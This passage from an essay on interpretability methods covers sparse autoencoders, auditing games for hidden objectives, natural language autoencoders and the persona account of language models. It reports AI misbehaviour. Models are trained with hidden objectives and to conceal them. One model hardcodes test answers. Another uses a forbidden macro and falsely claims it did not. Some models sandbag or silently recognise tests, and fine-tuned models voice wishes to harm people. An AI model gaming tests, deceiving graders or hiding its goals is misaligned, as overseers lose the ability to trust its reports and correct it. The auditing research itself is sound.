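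*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking, claiming in its subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It applies AxBench's ratings to Gemma-2-9B with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

Most of AxBench's alternatives to SAEs need someone to name the concept and provide examples of it first. SAEs produce their features without that help, so doing worse than a probe on a known concept doesn't show that they are useless for finding unknown ones. Marks is most interested in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't get labelled examples of it. For example, one classifier had learned to use gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. Researchers removed the SAE features that looked related to gender, which didn't require any examples labelled by gender. But someone later found that deleting gendered words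 from the text also worked well.

### Looking for a model's hidden objective

An auditing game is the proxy task in which researchers look for a goal or habit that colleagues have trained into a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. (A reward model is a network that grades another model's answers during training.)

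The training data included documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and hide why it did so. To win, a team had to find the common reason behind the model's odd behaviour.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. They could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The result shows that access matters, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Marks later said that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline for what SAEs did in the game.

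People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the secret the second time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, which can start afresh many times with different tools.

Researchers made 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models were trained on example conversations showing the behaviour, and half on documents describing it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

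The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and the team usually gave it one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. Some of the overall results were:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
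| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes varied pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper writes varied prompts, and the model plays the user | 53.2% |
| A helper writes varied first words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little on any type of model. On models that learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

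SAEs clearly helped in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in one of these models in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With SAE features, which pointed to regulation and criticism of governments, it succeeded in 8. But two of the helper tools raised the number to 15, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14.

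### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools separately, by checking whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check didn't always help the investigator.

The investigator sometimes didn't use the tools it was offered. In two thirds of the runs that included text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper tools worked better partly because they generated many varied attempts automatically.

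Other tools distracted the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to bad behaviour it didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. When the investigator was given the records from the safety test, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

The investigator could also have the right evidence and still not reach the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. Its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

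A description of that model's features would have been relevant and fairly short, but it didn't lead this reader to the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators may make better use of their tools. They also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because researchers deliberately put each behaviour in them.

But chatting with a model isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who could study only a model's outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

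### What people gain from simpler models and explanations

Earlier experiments tested people rather than AI agents, and measured things that these games don't. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it weighed them.

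People who saw the inner workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model but make it harder for them to catch its errors.

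Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five ways of explaining the decisions of classifiers that worked with text or tables. In one test, people studied explanations and then predicted the classifier's answers on new examples. In the other, they saw an answer and its explanation, and predicted how the answer would change if someone altered the input.

The explanations clearly helped in very few cases. A method called LIME, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed, helped people predict a model's answers about data in tables. Comparing an input with similar examples helped them predict how changes to the input would affect the answer. Participants' ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them, so researchers can't tell whether an explanation is usable just by asking people to rate it.

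Both experiments used models much simpler than today's chatbots, and people might use explanations of a chatbot differently. But the experiments show why studies should measure performance on each task separately.

### Describing activations in ordinary words

People can't use SAE features until someone works out what each one means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues try to avoid this step in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using the method that Yogesh criticised.

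A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second reconstructs the activation from this text alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. The setup resembles Alice's message to Bob, except that Alice writes in English and has a limit of about 500 tokens instead of a penalty for each bit.

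This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both copies on another model's summaries of what a language model might be thinking about at a given point in a text. The reconstructions then capture about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

The team tested whether the NLA's descriptions were related to the model's behaviour by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a carrot. The description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and used the second copy to turn the new text into an activation. Steering with the difference made the model use "mouse" or "house" as its rhyme instead about half the time. This is causal evidence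 that the description captured part of the plan, though some of the new lines were odd.

### When the description is wrong

NLAs sometimes invent content. In the rhyme experiment, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't appear in the prompt. For a text about Korean history, another description named a historical source that the text never mentioned.

The researchers can check statements about the prompt by reading it. They found that broad statements about a text's theme were more often correct than specific ones, and that most false statements were at least related to the subject. Statements that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so they look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

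Nobody can verify a statement about the model's thoughts, such as "the model suspects a trap", by comparing it with the prompt. The rules for judging statements about the prompt may also work for statements about thoughts, but the experiments on invented content don't test that.

SAEs and probes apply simple calculations to activations, so they are less able to add information that the activations don't contain. An NLA contains a whole language model, which could make inferences that the original model never made. Its text is easier to read than a list of SAE features but may be less faithful to the original model.

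### An auditing game with plain-language explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs are useful despite these errors, using the hidden-objective model that Marks and colleagues built. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find out that the model's habits were all ways of exploiting known biases in reward models.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without NLAs, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that connected this behaviour to reward model biases. SAEs revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not why the model added it.

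NLAs didn't always help. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented research paper, it often found the answer almost immediately by searching for "reward model", so the NLA was nearly a distraction. The NLA also didn't help the agent find significantly more of the model's odd habits. An NLA trained on activations from a later layer didn't mention reward models, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer could miss the answer.

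The scoring also calls for some caution because the team changed its grading method after finding that it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They checked the new version against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but it benefits tools like NLAs, and Anthropic developed NLAs and ran the test. Even with a success rate of 12% to 15%, agents without the training data usually failed.

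### What NLAs contributed to audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They then searched the training data and found such examples.

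This is good evidence of usefulness because it led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without the NLA. They say it is hard to imagine what question they could have asked a more targeted tool to get the same lead.

In a different example, researchers told Mythos Preview not to use macros (small automated scripts) in a training task, but it used one and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, includes NLA descriptions suggesting that the model meant this line to mislead whoever graded the task. The code shows that the claim was false, but the evidence about the model's intention comes mainly from the NLA.

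NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of the model's answers, and counted the answer if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed signs of recognising a test in 16% of cases where it could have taken destructive actions while writing code, 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

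The figures moved in the expected direction when the team made the tests more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. But the team warn against reading the figures as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, signs of suspicion appeared less often in the NLA's output than in the model's own writing. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer and may have missed the relevant part.

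The paper also says that a linear probe or a direct question to the model might detect the same thing. The figures therefore support using NLAs for this purpose but don't rule out a method that needs less compute. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each token it examines, so using one to read all of a long conversation is impractical.

### Whether compactness predicts usefulness

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features per token generally made better probes. Smith and colleagues found that most of their SAEs became harder to interpret as the number of active features rose. They measured this by asking a language model to describe when a feature was active and checking how well the description predicted the feature's activity on new text. So sparser SAEs seem to have features that are easier to describe but less useful for classification.

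Improvements in SAE design haven't clearly solved this problem. Kantamneni's team compared eight designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found that newer ones tended to work slightly better as probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In a separate post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels share Nanda's doubts about judging SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations.

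The relationship looks somewhat better for NLAs. As training improved their reconstructions, their descriptions generally became more informative about things the researchers could check, such as a user's occupation. But the rate of false statements stayed about the same, and the quality of the writing fell. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some NLAs produced garbled text that reconstructed activations increasingly well, even though it was useless to a human reader.

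The strongest evidence for compactness is that people could best predict the apartment model that used only two facts. However, seeing how a model worked made them worse at catching its mistakes. Compactness therefore seems to help people predict a simple model, but it isn't a reliable sign that an explanation will help with classification, steering or auditing.

These experiments are stronger evidence against the usual proxies for compactness than against description length itself. A linear probe for one concept is a single direction, while the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used have dictionaries of between 16,000 and a million directions. For the single question of whether a request is harmful, the probe is probably the shorter explanation once the dictionary is counted, and it also did better. The dictionary's length can be justified only if people use it for many questions, including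 ones they hadn't thought of when they trained it. To test the compression standard fairly, researchers would have to compare explanations by their full description length over a wide range of such questions and measure how much each one helps.

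## How a general account becomes empty

An account of a model's behaviour can be short and cover every case but still be empty. This happens when it would have fitted the opposite result equally well, and so rules nothing out. For example, someone could explain each of a chatbot's outputs by saying that the chatbot's training caused it. That explanation covers everything the chatbot has written, but it would have covered a completely different set of outputs just as well.

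### Deriving a fact from itself

This problem arose early for Kitcher's theory, which favours systems that derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument. The single pattern "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted statement, derives every accepted fact without explaining any of them. An example is "The chatbot refused, therefore the chatbot refused".

Kitcher's demand for stringency excludes the bare pattern "α, therefore α", since any statement fits it. But in 1981 he saw a way around this, which Gijsbers sets out. Someone could take a good pattern, such as the six-line one from genetics, list all its conclusions, and write a new pattern, "α, therefore α", with the instruction that α must come from this list. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is at least as stringent as the original, so it counts as equally unifying under Kitcher's theory. Doing this to every pattern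 in science would produce a system that is, by that theory, as unified as real science, but in which each fact explained only itself.

Kitcher therefore added a requirement that rules out spurious unification. A pattern's unification is spurious if relaxing its instructions, so that its blanks can hold any expression of the same grammatical type, would let it derive any sentence. The copied genetics pattern fails this requirement because, without its list, it is just "α, therefore α".

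Gijsbers argues that this requirement excludes some reasonable explanations and allows some bad ones. Suppose someone asks why a rose is red and learns that John planted it and that John plants only red roses. That is a reasonable explanation, but the requirement excludes it because its logical form, "α; if α then β; therefore β", could be used to derive anything once the instructions are relaxed. The circular argument "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes because it can only yield conclusions about things bigger than the moon.

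He finds Schurz and Lambert's theory more promising on this point. It counts the facts that people have to accept without deriving them from anything else. A new hypothesis carries a penalty, and each observation that people can derive from it adds a credit. One credit is smaller than the penalty, so a hypothesis that accounts for only one observation is a net loss. Deriving a fact from itself adds no credit, because the fact is still among the premises.

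The two-part code also shows that the copied pattern does not shorten the message. For Bob to use it, Alice would have to send him the list of allowed conclusions, which is no shorter than a plain list of the facts. She could instead send the genetics pattern and let him work out the list himself, but then he would not need the copied pattern.

The statement "The model refuses whatever triggers its refusal mechanism" adds nothing to a list of the model's refusals unless someone can identify the triggers without first looking at the refusals. Without that independent way to identify them, people can mistake the statement for a discovery about a mechanism.

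### Measuring emptiness in bits

Suppose we want to predict whether a model will refuse a prompt, and we know so little that we would otherwise toss a coin. We can score an account by how much it improves on the coin:

gain = log₂ P(outcome given the account) − log₂ ½

The account has to provide its probabilities before anyone sees the outcome. The table shows the gain in bits for four accounts:

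| Probability given to a refusal | Gain if the model refuses | Gain if it complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −5.64 |

The first account is empty because it gains nothing, whatever the outcome. The bolder accounts gain more when they are right and lose much more when they are wrong. An account that puts 0.9 on one outcome each time has to be right about 73% of the time to break even. Over ten prompts, it gains 5.3 bits if it is right nine times and loses about 1 bit if it is right seven times. An account that is right only seven times is overconfident but not empty, and its users can detect the overconfidence from the score.

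The probabilities of refusing and complying must add up to one, so no account can gain 0.85 bits from both outcomes. People can easily forget this when they explain a result afterwards, calling a chatbot cautious if it refuses and eager to please if it answers. Either explanation may sound good, but someone who has both available can explain any result. The view that language models play characters runs the same risk if its supporters describe the character only after reading the answer.

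We should compare an account's predictions with a coin toss only when we have no better baseline. If we already know that a model refuses 90% of questions about weapons, an account that assigns a 90% probability of refusal to every such question adds nothing. To add something, it would have to help us predict which of those questions the model won't refuse.

An account can also be empty about one question but informative about another. One example is the earlier account that a model's ten answers are either all honest or all dishonest.

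### Explanations that are hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a mechanistic explanation as valid only if it yields testable predictions. But people can rescue a failed explanation by adding an exception, and then another. The physicist David Deutsch has therefore argued that a good explanation must also be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit contrary results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this idea with a score:

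hv(E) = log P(data given E) − k(E)

The data are the observations people used to arrive at the explanation E, and k(E) measures the complexity of E. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, meaning that no small edit, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a word, would raise it.

If we use base-2 logarithms and measure complexity in bits, the score is the negative of the two-part code's total length. Rule A, which predicted refusals from four conditions and got 20 of 1,000 prompts wrong, took 188 bits, so it scores −188. A fifth condition that corrected one of these errors would take 10 bits to name and shorten the list of errors by only 5.6 bits, so the score would fall by 4.4. A condition that corrected two errors would shorten the list by 11.3 bits, and the score would rise by 1.3. Rule A is therefore hard to vary only if no single extra condition would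 correct two or more errors without causing new ones, and if dropping or exchanging a condition would not raise the score.

The measure penalises exceptions that people add to save an account from one awkward case. It also penalises words that don't affect the account's predictions. If someone explains refusals by "a deep concern for human welfare, which makes the model refuse questions about weapons", we can delete the first part without changing any prediction. The shorter explanation scores higher, so the original didn't have the highest possible score.

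But an empty account can be at a local maximum too. Suppose a model refuses a prompt if it mentions a dose or is in French, but not both, and each condition independently holds for half the prompts. Knowing only one condition still leaves the probability of refusal at one half. Adding either condition alone to the coin-toss account therefore lengthens it by 10 bits without improving its predictions, so no single addition improves the account. Adding both would predict all 1,000 answers. Whether the coin-toss account counts as hard to vary then depends on how many edits a "small" change can include, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define only informally.

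The score also uses only data that was already available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that an edit should reduce an explanation's success on new observations, but their formula doesn't include this. They treat success on new data as a separate virtue called fruitfulness. Finally, several rival explanations can each be at a local maximum, so being hard to vary doesn't show which is best.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

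Interpretability researchers can observe a model's outputs, and they can also change its internal states and see what happens. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against "just-so" stories that have no connection to the model's internal workings, and offers a theory for relating a network to a simpler algorithm. A test based on this theory can also become empty if researchers are free to decide what counts as a match between the two.

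A model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One candidate algorithm records whether the third name repeats the first name or the second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model uses this algorithm, researchers run it on a sentence where the third name repeats the first. They save the part of the activations that supposedly holds this record and insert it while the model processes the mango sentence. If the model follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts.

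Researchers also need a mapping that specifies which part of the activations holds the record. The simplest mapping picks out particular neurons. A more common, linear mapping rotates the whole set of activations and then picks out some of the resulting numbers. Researchers usually train the mapping so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

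- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as all possible texts do.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron in a suitable layer, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
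- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof starts from the second assumption, that every input has its own activations. The activations therefore identify the input, like a serial number. The mapping turns them into a new set of numbers and can encode the input's full identity in each one. The input is enough to work out every step of any algorithm, so each new number contains all the information the chosen algorithm needs.

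After a swap, the new numbers come from two inputs and form a combination that no single input would produce. The mapping must translate this combination back into activations, but nothing determines which ones, so it can use activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

So the network only has to keep its inputs apart and be able to produce each output, and the mapping supplies the rest. The copied genetics pattern similarly had its conclusions hidden in the instructions. Under the two-part code, Alice would have to send the mapping along with the algorithm, and the mapping is in effect an enormous table of answers.

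The proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits, which computers don't have, so it doesn't show that anyone could find such a mapping in practice. Sutter's team therefore trained flexible mappings on models with 31 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two larger models they tested had learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. Yet the team also achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they can't perform the task.

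For the largest model, the most flexible mapping gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings gave nearly perfect results only once the model was fully trained. In a much smaller network that had to compare pairs of inputs, flexible mappings reached over 80% before training.

One algorithm for the smaller network, which began by copying one of the inputs, stayed at around 50% with every mapping. The researchers think their mapping was too small to handle the copying. The practical danger is therefore narrower than the theorem suggests, because it depends on how flexible a mapping researchers can train. But a test that untrained models pass can't show that a trained model has learned the algorithm.

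### Clear features in untrained networks

SAEs face a similar difficulty. Researchers often judge them by how accurately written descriptions of their features predict when those features are active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on transformers with random weights.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they trained SAEs on the trained version and on versions with random weights, including some whose weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they also gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so that the network's input didn't show which words were repeated.

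A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. It was then given texts with certain words marked, and used the descriptions to judge whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

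Features in untrained networks tended to be active on only one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks were active on more words. A feature in an untrained network might be accurately described as "active on the word 'because'". This description isn't empty, since it correctly predicts when the feature is active. But its high score shouldn't be treated as evidence that a network has learned a concept, because an untrained network can get the same score.

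Heap's team suggest the structure may come from language itself. Most words and concepts appear in only a small fraction of texts, and a random network may preserve or even strengthen this pattern. They found some support for both possibilities in small artificial examples, but didn't establish which one accounts for their results.

They acknowledge that SAEs can find more in trained models, citing a chess study in which SAEs were much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. But they object to relying on average scores without comparing them to those from a random network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues this line of work by testing whether SAEs beat random baselines.

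### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when a network has learned its task, a test may fail to distinguish between rival explanations of how the network performs it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for the researchers to check a vast number of possible explanations.

The first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations produce XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Explaining the network means identifying which operations it uses and where.

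One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux's team removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for logical operations that matched each neuron's activity, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network by swapping internal states. The team tried only two algorithms and found both in the network, in 159 different ways in total, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

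Most of these explanations contradict each other, because they describe different operations or put the same operations in different places. Each one rules something out, since many other circuits failed the tests. But the tests can't help us choose between the circuits that passed. If we assume that exactly one of the 45,702 is right and that all are equally likely, we need about 15.5 more bits of evidence to identify it.

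Larger networks made the problem worse. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

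Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the explanations down to one either. The team also doubts that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

These are toy networks, and large language models might be different. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, though they could not search the whole network. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

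### Limiting the mappings and testing them on new inputs

Philosophers faced a version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that we must be able to match the system's states to the computation's, so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall that "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this standard was too weak.

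Geiger's team propose causal abstraction as a stricter standard. Suppose we change something inside the system, let it run, and translate the result into the terms of the computation. We must get the same result if we instead translate the change first and then run the computation. The results must match for any change we could make, as well as in normal operation.

Researchers still have to decide which translations to allow. Some translations only discard distinctions, such as replacing two neurons with a single variable that records whether their values are equal. Others divide the system into entirely new variables, and any reversible way of doing so passes the basic test. Sutter's proof uses mappings of this second kind.

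One solution is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiments, linear mappings followed the model's real ability much more closely than flexible ones did. But a linear mapping may miss something the network represents. For example, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too may add something the network lacks. Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies, and they recommend deciding case by case.

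Another solution is to require the explanation to hold on new inputs. Geiger's team think that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. Testing on new inputs means researchers have to fix the mapping before they see the results. They are then making a prediction that could be wrong, like the account that gives a refusal a probability of 0.9, and a table of old answers won't help them get it right.

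An experiment by Sutter's team supports this reply. They trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with a completely different set. Its accuracy was low, which suggests it had partly memorised the names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn one from limited data and use it on other inputs.

However, the flexible mappings in the main experiments did work on held-back test examples, and failed only when the names were also new. Test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in a way that would expose memorisation, which holding back examples at random doesn't ensure. To choose such inputs, researchers have to guess what the mapping might have memorised.

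Generalisation seems a good answer to Sutter's problem but does little to solve the one Méloux's team found. Apart from some random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the surviving circuits already handle them correctly, so new inputs can't separate these explanations. They might still predict different results when someone alters another part of the network, which is one reason Méloux's team favour stricter tests that account for all the network's internal states, including those a circuit leaves out.

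### Whether a useful explanation can be empty

Kitcher and Salmon objected to van Fraassen that people who may choose what counts as relevant can accept an empty explanation. This objection still applies if a pragmatist doesn't mind having thousands of explanations as long as the chosen one is useful.

Measuring what people do with an explanation is a better safeguard against empty explanations than letting them decide what is relevant. An explanation that reads the same whatever caused a fault has no value by Hullman's measure, because it can't help an engineer choose between rewriting an instruction and retraining the model.

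But a tool can help for reasons unrelated to the explanation of how it works. Suppose an engineer receives a list of features that supposedly cause a fault, with the prompts on which each is most active. While reading the prompts, she notices that one of her instructions is unclear and fixes it. The tool has saved her several days of work. Yet the features may have had no connection to the fault, and a random selection of prompts might have helped just as much.

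Comparing engineers with and without the tool wouldn't show whether its account of the model's features helps them. A better experiment would add a placebo group, who receive a similar list with features taken from an untrained network. If they do as well as the engineers with the real list, the tool is useful but its account of the features contributes nothing.

Researchers disagree about explanations found by swapping a model's internal states. Makelov and colleagues argued that such a swap can activate a normally dormant pathway, so that the output changes as predicted but researchers get a false picture of the mechanism. In reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side states what it wants the explanation for.

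The two sides are also defending different claims. "Changing this part of the activations changes the answer" is a modest claim, but it could have turned out to be false, so it isn't empty. "The model normally uses this part to find the answer" is a larger claim, and the same intervention doesn't support it if a dormant pathway would have produced the same result. The modest claim may be enough for someone who only wants to steer this model, but predicting what the model will do without intervention requires the larger claim, and therefore a test that a dormant pathway would fail.

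## Two general accounts of language models put to the test

Explanations that try to cover nearly everything a language model does run the greatest risk of being empty, because a supporter can usually make them fit the next result. One such account holds that an AI assistant behaves like a character in a story, and its supporters have mostly applied it to results they already knew. Another starts from the fact that developers train language models to predict the next word. Researchers used this account to work out where models should fail before testing them.

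### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) names the character account and states it carefully. It starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text. Representing what characters want and know helps the model continue, for example, a story about two colleagues who want the same job. The model therefore learns to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems in films.

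In post-training, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the answers they like. According to the persona selection model (PSM), this mostly settles which character the assistant is. The rule resembles Bayes' rule:

P(character given answer) ∝ P(answer given character) × P(character)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Training on an answer gives more weight to characters who would probably have given it and less to the others. To predict the effect of a training example, we should ask what sort of person would give this answer to this question, and expect the assistant to become more like that person.

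Some of the evidence is behavioural. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might say this, but nobody would train an assistant to say it.

Marks and colleagues also cite work on features inside models that are active when people in the training text are sarcastic or secretive. Steering with these features makes the assistant sarcastic or secretive too. They warn that this evidence may be biased, because features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find more of them.

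### Insecure code and old bird names

The best-known evidence for PSM is emergent misalignment, a result that surprised most researchers. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write code with security holes. When they asked it about unrelated things, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

According to PSM, someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training a model on such code makes it more likely to take on a character like this, and so to behave badly in other conversations too.

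The same reasoning applies to other odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Another model learned to answer like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

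PSM does well by the compression standard here, because one short rule connects code, birds and films that otherwise have nothing in common.

The control experiments in *Emergent Misalignment* are stronger evidence than the main result. The researchers trained one control group on the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code. These models didn't give misaligned answers, and neither did models trained on secure code or models trained to comply with harmful requests. An explanation that mentions only the code can't account for the difference between the two groups trained on the same insecure code. PSM can, because writing insecure code for someone who wants it isn't a sign of malice.

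Developers can use this effect deliberately through inoculation prompting. When they expect some training answers to contain bad behaviour, they rewrite the prompts to ask for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully on stage instead of for actual bullying, so that the child learns to act rather than to bully.

### Advice for developers

PSM leads to other non-obvious advice. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret. The developer could train it to answer "I don't have one" or "I can't share that", and either answer would keep the secret. But the first is a lie, so PSM predicts that training on it will make the assistant more willing to lie in general.

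Training a model to deny having emotions might go wrong in a similar way, if the denials best fit a character who is hiding something. Marks and colleagues also want more stories about admirable AI systems in the training data, since an assistant that learns it is an AI may otherwise draw on characters such as HAL 9000. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour to pre-training shifted the finished assistant's behaviour in the same direction. Members of that team have since said that the method did not protect models from emergent misalignment when they were later fine-tuned on risky advice.

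PSM suggests that auditors look for familiar traits, such as deceit, ambition or resentment. The language model should represent these traits much as it represents them in people, so researchers could train probes for them on ordinary text.

### Whether the opposite result would have fitted too

A commenter on the post objected that PSM's supporters could have explained most of this evidence equally well if it had come out the other way. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, supporters could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless or badly taught programmers who mean no harm. A model that learned to write such code and stayed friendly would then have fit PSM's predictions. The commenter concluded that correct predictions of surprising new results would be worth much more than explanations of old ones.

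Marks replied that the training data don't look like the work of careless people, because the model adds security holes for no apparent reason. The critic disagreed, saying that badly taught programmers write code every day that is vulnerable to a common database attack, and that people sometimes give everyone full access to a file just to make error messages go away. Marks then explained that in the data, a user asks for help with a program and the model fills in a few missing lines, which always contain a security hole. He estimated that in about a sixth of the examples, the model gives everyone full access to a file without being asked. Another example uses a Python tool whose documentation warns in a large red box against using it on untrusted data.

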